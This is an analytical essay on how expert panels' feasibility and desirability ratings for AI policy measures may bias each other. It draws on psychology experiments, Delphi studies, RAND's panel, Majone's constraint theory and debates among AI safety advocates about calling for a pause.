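In the first experiment in Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a Palo Alto shopping mall and on the Stanford campus in the week before the US presidential election of November 2000. The survey began with a forecast, supposedly from analysts with an excellent record. There were five versions of the forecast, ranging from a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore, through a tie, to an equally large win for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

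Republicans liked either candidate, Bush or Gore, more when the forecast favoured him. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed to be losing, and showed a weak tendency to like Bush more when Bush seemed to be winning. People who belonged to neither party didn't change their ratings. The test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.4 between a candidate's stated chances and his rating among Republicans, and about 0.2 between Gore's chances and his rating among Democrats. Kay and colleagues use "sour grapes" for liking a preferred outcome less when it seems unlikely, and "sweet lemons" for liking an unwelcome outcome more when it seems likely.

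A candidate who leads the polls is also popular, and people may take his popularity as evidence that he is good. The second experiment avoided this problem by using a forecast from university trustees, which doesn't show what other students want. Researchers told 203 Stanford students that the trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. Depending on the version, the change was a small or very large increase or decrease. The students still rated a large cut as less desirable when it was less likely, and a large increase as less undesirable when it was more likely. The stated chance did not affect their ratings of small changes.

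In both experiments, only people with something at stake rationalised. This makes the results more relevant to AI panels, because panelists have often spent years working on the measures they rate. But an expert who has published arguments for mandatory audits has more reason to stick to her opinion than a student who has just heard about a fee change. Kay and colleagues also note theories that predict the opposite effect, where something becomes more attractive as it becomes harder to get. An advocate who hears that licensing has little chance of becoming law may become more committed to it.

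The evidence that involvement matters is not very strong. Four tests compared how the odds affected involved and uninvolved people, and their p-values ranged from about 0.03 to 0.07, around the usual cutoff of 0.05. A test of all the tuition results together gave clearer evidence. The stated odds also changed students' beliefs less than one might expect. In a check with 183 other students, those told the change had a 20% chance rated its likelihood an average of 4.26 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.63 for those told 50% and 6.00 for those told 80%.

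Earlier research was mixed. McGuire and McGuire found no rationalisation in 1991, which Kay and colleagues attributed to the use of events that students didn't care about, such as higher ticket prices for sports matches. Their tuition experiment tested that explanation by varying the size of the change, and the results supported it. The experiment also loosely replicated the election result, with different people and a different subject. Better evidence would come from an independent team repeating either experiment with the same procedure and a larger sample, but no such replication seems to be widely known.

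### When an expected change takes effect

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, of what happens when an expected change takes effect. The changes were a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. According to the abstract, as quoted by the science blog MindBlog (2018), people rationalised each change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before.

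Other events between the two surveys, such as news coverage or the winner's own conduct, could also change people's opinions, a weakness Kay and colleagues had pointed out in older election studies. This is less likely over a few days than over months, and it would be a coincidence if unrelated news had pushed opinion the same way in all three cases. But people also learn in the first days of a bottle ban how much of a nuisance it is, which could explain some of the change.

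The timing of the effects Laurin found suggests that a forecast alone affects opinion less than a change that has happened. Experts who rate a proposal on a questionnaire are only anticipating it, so their desirability ratings should shift less than they would after enactment. But if an audit law looks unlikely, the expected outcome is that developers will continue without compulsory audits, as they have for years. Experts could therefore have rationalised the absence of compulsory audits long before a panel met, in which case every round of its ratings would reflect that.

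Yearly audits start in Illinois in 2028, which will be a chance to look for the effect. If Laurin is right, opinions of audits should improve around 1 January, before anyone has seen an audit report. If a panel rates audits more highly that spring than it did the previous autumn, its members might simply have got used to them. The reverse might have happened on RAND's panel, which answered around the start of Trump's second term. Panelists who adjusted to the new government might have come to see strict federal rules as less desirable as well as less feasible.

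### Wishful thinking

Surveys support the old belief that people expect what they want. Before the 1932 presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But these figures don't show that wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier. People may come to support the candidate they expect to win, or the same news may raise both their opinion of a candidate and their estimate of his chances. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore reviews only experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome.

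In a typical experiment, a participant draws a card from a pack in which, say, half the cards are marked. A marked card wins money in one condition and loses money in the other. Before drawing, the participant either predicts whether the card will be marked or estimates the probability that it will be. The more realistic experiments used contests such as darts or trivia, in which participants wanted one side to win.

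| Setting | What people were asked for | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance | A probability or their confidence | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Contests and similar events | A probability | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is substantial. If 40% of people predict a marked card when it would cost them money, about 60% would predict one when it would win them money. Yet people's stated probabilities in the same kind of game hardly changed. This is probably because people who know the chance is even have no good basis for predicting either outcome, so they guess the one they would like. Five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) supported this "biased guessing"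 account.

This is another reason for panel organisers to ask for percentages. A panelist who has to answer yes or no to "Will Congress require audits by 2030?" can guess the answer she hopes for when she is unsure. If asked for a probability, she can say 10%. A rating from 1 to 5 is closer to a probability than to a yes-or-no prediction, so it should be less open to wishful guessing.

The tiny effect on probabilities in card games may be misleading, however, because participants could work out the right answer from the pack. Nobody can do this for legislation, which is more like the contests in the last row, where results varied a lot. In two experiments, people assigned to arbitrary teams rated their own side's chance of winning at darts 3 to 10 points higher than the other side did. In another study, participants judged who would win a contest at estimating numbers of dots. They were too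 hopeful about the contestant whose win would earn them money, but only when they had first seen the result of an opening round. With no evidence to interpret, they stayed neutral.

Experts on AI policy have plenty of evidence that they can interpret differently. One may see a committee hearing as progress towards an audit law, while another sees it as a substitute for one. In a trivia experiment by Krizan and Windschitl, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy subjects such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music. They seem to have thought mostly about their own side and overlooked that the opponent would find the hard questions hard too. Advocates may make the same mistake about a difficult bill if they focus on their own side's shortage of votes and forget that the opposition has its own divisions.

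An effect of a fifth of a standard deviation is small. On the European panel's five-point probability scale, it would raise a measure's average rating by about 0.2, which is roughly the sampling error of each average.

The effect could be larger when nobody will check the answer. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people hold back their wishes when they know that events will prove them right or wrong. Experts who rate feasibility with no deadline have no such reason to hold back. The experimental support for this is weak, though, since instructions or payments that encouraged accuracy lowered the odds ratio only from 2.31 to 2.09. In *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011), football fans who made predictions every week of the 2008 National Football League season remained too optimistic about their favourite teams despite rewards for accuracy and regular feedback.

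Krizan and Windschitl left out outcomes that people can influence, because a runner who badly wants to win trains harder and so has a better chance. Some AI panelists can also influence the outcomes they forecast. If the head of an advocacy group plans to spend two years campaigning for an audit law, she can reasonably give it better odds than a law she doesn't care about. To measure her wishful thinking, researchers would first have to subtract the effect of her work.

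### Desirability bias in Delphi panels

Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analysed six Delphi studies in *Desirability bias in foresight* and found that panellists systematically gave higher probabilities to future developments they wanted. According to a description of a draft of the paper on the futures studies blog Hinesight, panellists also underestimated the probability of undesirable events, and the bias affects experts and lay people alike. Ecken and colleagues are most concerned about panels whose members share the same strong wish. Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions, so a panel on which nearly everyone favours regulation could be badly biased and still report a firm consensus.

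They propose a calculation that researchers can run after a study to estimate how much the bias affected its results. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, look for ways to reduce the bias beforehand by changing the study's design. They class desirability bias among the problems that affect panelists' first estimates, before anyone has seen the group's answers. Adding rounds may therefore not remove the bias, because the group result that panelists see in the second round already reflects their shared wishes.

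Unlike the experiments with cards and darts, the Delphi studies did not vary how much the panelists wanted each outcome. The pattern that Ecken and colleagues found could therefore also come from rationalisation, in which experts come to like what they expect, or even from good judgment. An expert may like incident reporting because it is simple to carry out, and simple measures may well pass more often. A researcher could tell wishful thinking from good judgment by scoring the forecasts later. If the developments panelists wanted happened less often than they had predicted, and the unwanted ones more often, the panelists were thinking wishfully.

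### What the European averages can't settle

For AI policy, the best available numbers are the average probability and desirability ratings that Ojanen and colleagues published for eight statements. If experts either hope for what they expect or expect what they hope for, the two columns should rise together. A correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. To calculate it, one takes each statement's distance from the average of its column, multiplies the two distances, adds up the products, and divides by a number that reflects how spread out the columns are:

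r = sum of (probability distance × desirability distance) / √(sum of squared probability distances × sum of squared desirability distances)

Across all eight statements, the correlation between likelihood and desirability is −1.468 / √(1.683 × 7.522), or −0.41, which suggests that the experts thought desirable outcomes less likely. But one statement, that AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up, contributes −1.865 to the numerator because the panel thought it both very likely and very undesirable. The other seven together contribute +0.397. Removing that statement makes the correlation positive, and removing others changes the sign again.

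| Statements included | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | −0.41 | −0.87 to +0.41 |
| All except the pace of AI | 7 | +0.59 | −0.30 to +0.93 |
| The six developments the panel favoured | 6 | +0.22 | −0.72 to +0.88 |
| Those six except severe restrictions on models | 5 | −0.70 | −0.98 to +0.48 |

The six favoured developments are the most relevant set, because the other two statements describe regulation failing, not something a government might adopt. Their correlation of +0.22 is in the direction either influence would produce, but the interval runs from a strong negative relationship to an almost perfect positive one. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the statements as a random sample of possible policies, although the researchers chose them. Dropping the item on restrictions makes the correlation strongly negative.

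The six probability averages also have a standard deviation of only 0.20, about the same as the sampling error of each, so desirability is being correlated largely with noise.

Averages can also hide what individuals do, and a larger set of statements would not remove this difficulty. Suppose three experts rate the probability of mandatory audits at 1, 2 and 3, and their desirability at 3, 4 and 5, in the same order. For voluntary standards, their ratings are 3, 4 and 5 for probability and 1, 2 and 3 for desirability. For each measure, the experts who think it more likely also like it more. Yet audits average 2 for probability and 4 for desirability, while voluntary standards average 4 and 2, so the averages are perfectly negatively correlated.

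The individual answers would therefore be far more useful than the averages, because they would show whether respondents who thought citizen panels more likely also liked them more, and likewise for every other statement. But each question asked for both ratings at once, so even a strong link would not show which rating had influenced the other.

Citizen participation came narrowly last when the panel ranked five priorities, possibly because the experts doubted it was feasible. If such doubts affected the ranking, the experts must have already had them, because the ranking was question 8 and they weren't asked to rate the probability of citizen panels until question 14.

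### RAND's three rounds

Romanosky and colleagues' data could show whether desirability ratings fell along with feasibility ratings over their panel's three rounds. RAND's published summary reports growing scepticism about feasibility but does not give desirability scores for each round.

If desirability ratings held steady while feasibility ratings fell, that would be fairly good evidence that the experts judged the two separately. If both fell, there would be at least two explanations. The experts might have come to see measures as less desirable because they no longer expected them to pass, or one argument might have lowered both ratings. For example, a panelist who pointed out that few firms are competent to audit a frontier model would have given the others a reason to think an audit mandate both less useful and harder to pass.

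The individual answers could narrow this down. With 24 experts and 11 categories, each round has up to 264 pairs of ratings. A researcher could check whether experts who lowered a category's feasibility rating in the second round then lowered its desirability rating in the third, and whether this happened more often than the reverse. The order of the changes would help show whether one rating influenced the other, but a single argument could also have changed both ratings at different times.

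### A randomised test

To test whether thinking about feasibility changes what experts find desirable, an organiser could randomly assign them to one of three questionnaires. One group would rate each measure's desirability before feasibility is mentioned, a second would rate feasibility and then desirability, and a third would rate only desirability. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their politics and expertise, so a consistent difference in their desirability ratings would come from the questionnaire.

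A fourth group that rated only feasibility would let the same study test wishful thinking. If experts who had just said how much they wanted an audit law gave it better odds than this group did, being asked about desirability would have raised their feasibility ratings. The fourth group's ratings would also provide an independent measure of which proposals look feasible.

Rationalisation should raise the ratings of measures that look feasible and lower the ratings of those that don't, so the comparison has to account for how feasible each measure looks. The invented figures below assume that licensing looks hopeless and incident reporting looks easy to pass.

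| Measure | Feasibility | Desirability, rated alone | Desirability, rated after feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Incident reporting | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Average | | 3.95 | 3.85 |

The average falls by only 0.1, which most researchers would dismiss, but the ranking of the two measures reverses. Licensing is slightly ahead when experts rate desirability alone and half a point behind when they think about feasibility first. A government that asked experts which measure was most desirable would get a different answer depending on the order of the questions.

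A null result would be harder to interpret. Experts on AI policy know roughly which measures Congress dislikes, and those beliefs may affect their desirability ratings whether or not a questionnaire mentions them. A stronger test would change participants' beliefs, as Kay and colleagues did. The organiser could find a bill whose committee has just scheduled a vote, tell half the panel before they rate it, and tell the other half afterwards. This involves no deception, and the scheduling of a vote is weak evidence of whether the bill is any good. The organiser would also have to check that the news had changed the experts' estimates of the bill's chances, since the Stanford students barely distinguished a 20% chance from a 50% one.

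The main obstacle is the small number of experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the rating of one measure, researchers would need about 390 people in each group. If RAND's 24 experts had been split into two groups of 12, researchers could have reliably detected only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, far more than the experiments give reason to expect. With the 272 experts Saeri and colleagues recruited, in three groups of about 90, they could have detected a difference of about 0.4. Pooling the answers on a dozen measures would let researchers detect somewhat smaller differences. Several organisers could also agree to randomise the order of the same two questions and combine their results, which would take each of them almost no extra work because online questionnaires can shuffle questions automatically.

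## Arguments over letting feasibility decide what to recommend

An expert who separates her hopes from her forecasts still has to decide what to recommend to a government. She may think licensing is the best measure but incident reporting is the most likely to pass. Whether she should recommend licensing, reporting or both depends partly on values, which can't be settled by studying past bills, and partly on how people respond to the recommendation.

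### What a long shot is worth

Advocates have limited time, so a modest measure that is more likely to pass can deserve more of it than a stronger one. Suppose a licensing law would do 10 units of good and an incident-reporting law 2, and an advocacy group has the staff to campaign for only one of them. With the group's help, licensing has a 2% chance of becoming law and reporting has a 15% chance. Multiplying each chance by the benefit gives 0.2 for licensing and 0.3 for reporting, so the group should campaign for reporting.

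A small error in the odds can reverse this. Licensing is the better choice if its chance of becoming law is above 3%, and a panelist would probably rate both a 2% chance and a 4% chance as 1 out of 5.

The calculation also credits the group with laws that would have passed anyway. What matters is how much the campaign raises each law's chances:

| | Incident reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if it becomes law | 2 | 10 |
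| Chance without the group | 12% | 1% |
| Chance with the group | 15% | 2% |
| Chance with the group × benefit | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gain from the group's work | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Licensing is now ahead, even though every figure in the first calculation was right. Reporting has good odds partly because other people are already working on it. A panel could estimate how much a year's work by five people would raise a measure's chances, but the panelists would mostly be guessing, since research on lobbying offers little help.

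A reporting law might also help licensing later by giving officials a record of accidents, or hurt it by letting legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. In this example, the group should go back to preferring the reporting law only if it would raise licensing's chances by more than 13 percentage points.

### Standards that nobody will meet

This arithmetic gives the expert no reason to think less of licensing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that the most basic principles of justice don't depend on facts. If a fact supports a principle, he reasoned, a deeper principle explains why the fact matters, and the chain eventually ends in a principle that rests on no fact. For example, someone may favour audits because companies hide their models' flaws. That fact matters only if people ought to be able to learn about dangers that others impose on them, a principle that would hold even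 if every company were honest. Cohen distinguished such principles from the rules a society adopts for practical purposes, which should take account of facts, including what people will accept.

A desirability rating concerns a proposed law, so facts about how the law would work should affect the rating, but the chance that Congress passes the law is not one of those facts.

David Estlund defends unpopular standards in a different way. Like Brennan and Southwood, he judges feasibility by what would happen if people tried. Carey (2025) explains in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that, as a result, being unwilling to do something doesn't excuse people from doing it, except in rare pathological cases. On this view, a forecast that senators will reject an audit law neither shows that they would be right to reject it nor excuses them if an unaudited model later causes a disaster.

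Other philosophers tie their standards more closely to existing politics. Cozzaglio and Favara (2021) describe how John Rawls devoted one branch of his theory to what justice requires under actual feasibility constraints. The strongest reason to do this is that an ideal can be a poor guide to choosing among the remaining options when the ideal is out of reach. Economists call this the problem of the second best. For example, a worldwide pause in AI development might be the best policy, while a pause by only the most careful companies might be worse than no pause because less careful companies would take the lead. An adviser who knows only the ideal could recommend the partial pause because it seems closest to that ideal.

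Carey thinks philosophers are wrong to look for a single purpose behind feasibility judgments. He says people use them to decide whether a proposal is worth discussing, to predict whether it will succeed, to compare it with alternatives, and to decide whether someone deserves blame for not acting. Nicholas Southwood, his main opponent, accepts only the first of these purposes. Carey's list is more useful for interpreting a panel's scores, because an expert who gives mandatory audits 1 out of 5 may mean only that she expects them to fail. If a minister reads the score as advice that audits aren't worth discussing, he will drop a measure that she might want him to fight for.

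### How analysts come to treat constraints as fixed

Policy analysts once tended to leave politics to politicians. Meltsner (1972), in *Political feasibility and policy analysis*, wanted them to study it systematically by identifying the actors, their motives, beliefs and resources, and where decisions are made. A 1991 article with the same title still criticized most analytical techniques for giving no weight to political factors, although these might explain more than anything else.

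An analyst who follows Meltsner's advice produces a description of who wants what on a particular date. Underdal (1991) notes that people studying the feasibility of a solution normally take the institutions, the actors' preferences and their political resources as given. This is sensible for a vote next month, but all three can change over the five to ten years that RAND's panel considered. An analyst who uses today's description to eliminate options is assuming that they will stay the same.

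Majone (1974), in *The Role of Constraints in Policy Analysis*, explains why this mistake is hard to notice. He separates three kinds of constraint. Logical constraints hold whatever anyone does. Empirical constraints come from evidence about how the world works, so new evidence can change them. Policy constraints come from a decision or convention, as when a manager looking for savings refuses to consider any cut in service. Once an analyst adopts a policy constraint, it rules out options as effectively as the other two. An adviser might leave some tests off a shortlist of AI measures because nobody knows how to run them, and leave off a licensing law because the adviser thinks Congress would never pass it. Someone reading the shortlist could not tell that the two were left out for different reasons.

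Majone's remedy is to calculate what relaxing a policy constraint would gain. Suppose the best measure that doesn't need Congress is certain to be adopted and would do 3 units of good, while the best federal measure would do 10. Ruling out federal measures then gives up as many as 7 units. If advocates can pursue only one of the two, the federal measure is the better choice when its chance of passing is above 30%. An adviser who reports that threshold, instead of leaving the federal measure off the list, lets readers disagree about the odds.

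He also points out that if one player chooses the goal and another is free to choose the constraints, the second can make the first player's power "largely illusory". For example, a minister may set the goal of preventing catastrophic accidents, but if a panel counts a measure as feasible only when industry would accept it, the panel has made most of the decision.

Majone later advised, in *On the Notion of Political Feasibility*, that anyone who calls a measure infeasible should name the constraint that makes it so. Naming the constraint also affects what advocates do next. "Congress won't require audits" could mean that companies object to the cost, that the bill is short of 60 votes in the Senate, or that a committee chair won't schedule it. Advocates would respond to the first obstacle by sharing the cost, to the second by looking for Republican sponsors, and to the third by waiting for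 a new chair. The November 2026 midterms will bring new chairs but won't change the companies' objections.

Constraints can be an excuse for timidity, but studying them is also useful. Majone attributes much of the progress of social science, especially economics, to the study of utopian proposals that ignored constraints. An advocate has to ask what is blocking her bill to find out which obstacles she could remove.

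### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A feasibility rating could work the same way:

1. A panel gives licensing 1.5 out of 5.
2. A foundation's adviser, who needs a shortlist of three measures, leaves licensing off it.
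3. The lawyers who might have written a model bill take other work, so a sympathetic senator who asks for a draft finds that nobody has one.
4. The session ends without a licensing bill. The next panel takes this as further evidence that licensing is infeasible and gives it 1.2.

At no point has anybody argued against licensing.

Suppose an audit law has a 60% chance of being seriously attempted and, if attempted, a 10% chance of passing, so its overall chance is 6%. If a panel forecasts 6% and the funders stay, the forecast is exactly right. But a forecast of 1% would also be exactly right if it drove away enough funders to cut the chance of an attempt to 10%.

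Scoring makes the problem worse because it favours pessimistic forecasts. A well-calibrated forecast of p has an average Brier score of p × (1 − p), and lower scores are better. The 6% forecast would average 0.056 and the 1% forecast 0.010, so someone comparing the panels years later would conclude that the discouraging one had been more skilful.

A forecast can also defeat itself, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy. Suppose analysts give a popular bill a 5% chance, and its alarmed supporters raise money and call their representatives until the real chance is 25%. If the bill passes, the forecast scores 0.90, close to the worst possible, even though 5% may have been right had nobody read it. A low rating seems more likely to discourage funders who read it before any bill exists, since they can easily put their money elsewhere. A low forecast for a bill close to a vote mostly reaches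 people who are already committed, and it may rouse them.

RAND's panel happened to avoid most of this problem because its members answered in early 2025 but RAND didn't publish the results until 25 March 2026. California and New York had already enacted their frontier AI laws by then, so the published ratings can't have discouraged them. The ratings probably also had little effect on the Illinois audit mandate, which the legislature passed only two months later. The panelists might have acted on what they learned from one another, but there were only 24 of them. Legislative outcomes from 2027 onwards will be harder to interpret because the published ratings may have influenced them.

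Researchers could measure how feasibility ratings affect legislation by sending a panel's ratings to legislators in 25 randomly chosen states and withholding them from the other 25. Too few bills pass to usefully compare enacted laws, so they would have to count the states in each group where a bill was introduced. Even then, they could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall from 60% of states to 20%.

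### RAND's advice to work around Washington

Romanosky and colleagues advise concentrating on promising measures that need no federal action. This advice bases what to recommend on a forecast, although they worded it cautiously and didn't say that federal rules would be bad.

The best defence of the advice is that time is short. If a comprehensive federal law is unlikely for five to ten years, and a catastrophe could come sooner, it makes sense to do what can be done now. In another RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that governments alone probably won't manage the risks of the most advanced AI in time, because private companies do most of the frontier research and the technology moves faster than regulation. They used interviews and five simulation exercises to list steps that are feasible under existing law. Large customers,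 investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business, and frontier developers could write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Cibralic and colleagues also expect private efforts to inform and reinforce public policy, which partly answers the worry about self-fulfilling forecasts. If insurers started demanding outside audits, firms would learn how to audit frontier models, and legislators could no longer object that nobody knows how. Working around Congress for a few years might then make a federal law more likely.

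The advice is less useful for deciding how to spend money. Voluntary standards have good prospects partly because large developers have already begun writing safety frameworks. As with incident reporting in the example above, a campaign for something companies are already doing may add very little. RAND's summary contains no estimate of what decisionmakers would lose by neglecting federal measures, so a reader can't tell whether a 5% chance of a federal law would justify working on one.

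Who receives the advice also matters. A foundation can reasonably treat Congress's reluctance as a fact about the world, but a senator who does the same is citing her own unwillingness as a reason not to act. The father in Brennan and Southwood's example does this when he claims he couldn't get to his daughter's hockey game.

### The dispute among AI safety advocates

People who agree that advanced AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to ask governments for what might pass or for what they think is needed. In 2023, many of them debated whether to call for a pause in AI development. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him. But he worried that campaigning for a pause would produce only a partial one, which might apply in some countries while researchers moved to others, or might ban large training runs but not better algorithms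 or more hardware. He thought progress could be extraordinarily fast once such a pause ended. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander added the objection that a poorly enforced pause would mainly hurt the companies most concerned about safety, because they would be the most likely to comply.

Gabriel Alfour rejects this kind of caution. He started the main campaign of ControlAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that most AI policy organisations act as if persuasion were the main obstacle, so they worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider acceptable in politics. He thinks most politicians have never heard of the risk from superintelligence, and he plans to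 inform every one of them before considering "practical compromises". ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* gives the same diagnosis and advises, "Just tell the truth!"

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that listeners pick up on shame, so people who present their fears as embarrassing teach others to dismiss them. He also suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something radical for evidence that it would go over badly. If he is right, some low feasibility ratings reflect how awkward the expert would feel proposing the measure.

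ControlAI's record gives some support to this. The group has briefed more than 150 British politicians, and 35 members of Parliament had signed its statement by the time of an argument in the comments under Alfour's post. One critic there denied that the signatures showed the approach was working. Both sides have a point. The signatures are evidence against the prediction that politicians would refuse to be associated with extinction risk. But they are only weak evidence that Parliament would vote for a ban, since 35 members are about 5% of the House of Commons and signing a statement is much easier than voting for a law that powerful companies oppose.

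*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives a better basis for comparison. It compares the group's recruitment of politicians with that of eight other British campaigns, taking account of their staff and the advantages each started with. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, began by recruiting members of Parliament and ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. This shows that signatures can lead to a statute, but finding out how often they do would require following most of the other campaigns for years.

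*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) takes the opposing view and recommends starting from what voters already care about. It describes more than 800 community groups in 49 US states organising against data centres, and a candidate in New Mexico who ran for local office to oppose a $165 billion project. These groups could give AI safety campaigns the supporters they lack, but they want a different law. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose banning new US data centres because the ban wouldn't directly address the danger and people could still build dangerous AI.

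Much of the dispute is about how much good a partial measure does. ControlAI won't support policies that leave the extinction risk in place, which makes sense if such policies do almost no good. Karnofsky fears that some partial measures would do harm. Both therefore agree that a partial pause might not be worth having, but they disagree about whether asking for a full pause is likely to produce a full one or a partial one.

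*The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) quotes tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries about as hard as it does today, and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. On those estimates, each percentage point added to the chance of such an agreement would cut the risk by 0.38 points, so a modest law certain to cut the risk by one point would do roughly as much good as raising the agreement's chances by 2.6 points. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. If the agreement cut the risk by half as much, its chances would have to rise by 5.3 points to match the modest law. An advocate who thinks a year of campaigning could raise them that much should campaign for the agreement, and one who expects a rise of only a tenth of a point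 should work on the modest law.

### Rankings with viability built in

Researchers have begun to automate parts of this choice. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score how strongly an AI bill emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They deliberately don't judge whether the bill is effective or desirable, and they leave political viability to policymakers. This keeps forecasts out of the scores, but someone still has to estimate a bill's odds of passing before choosing it, and may not write the estimate down.

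*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) includes viability in its ranking of policies. The study took ideas from members of the public for policies to reduce three harms that AI could cause in the media, such as political manipulation. A language model rewrote short stories about each harm as if certain policies were in force, and another step estimated how much less severe the harm had become. An algorithm searched for the combinations of policies that best balanced this improvement against cost and public support.

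The four researchers scored viability themselves. Each rated the cost of every policy from 1 to 3, or gave it a 4 for "nonviable", and a single 4 removed the policy. This rule removed nine of the 31 ideas on political manipulation. The researchers' ratings agreed only moderately, and one researcher could exclude a policy that the others considered viable. If each of four judges wrongly rejected 5% of good policies, independently of the others, together they would remove about 19% of them.

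Some of the vetoes are easy to defend. The researchers rejected government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news because it would threaten press freedom. They also rejected requiring social media companies to label AI-generated posts, because no technology can identify all of them. But a government can pass a law that companies can only partly obey. Since September 2025, China has required platforms to label posts they suspect are AI-generated. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their scale combines legal, political and technical viability, and they recommend that real users assemble a broader panel that includes policymakers.

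Setting the algorithm to ignore cost also switched off the veto, and it then chose at least one nonviable policy in 67% of runs. The researchers take this as evidence that experts are needed. It could equally mean that the experts had ruled out some of the policies that the model predicted would work best. Running the algorithm with and without the vetoed policies, with all other settings unchanged, would show how much expected benefit was lost because of the veto. Majone recommended this calculation in 1974.
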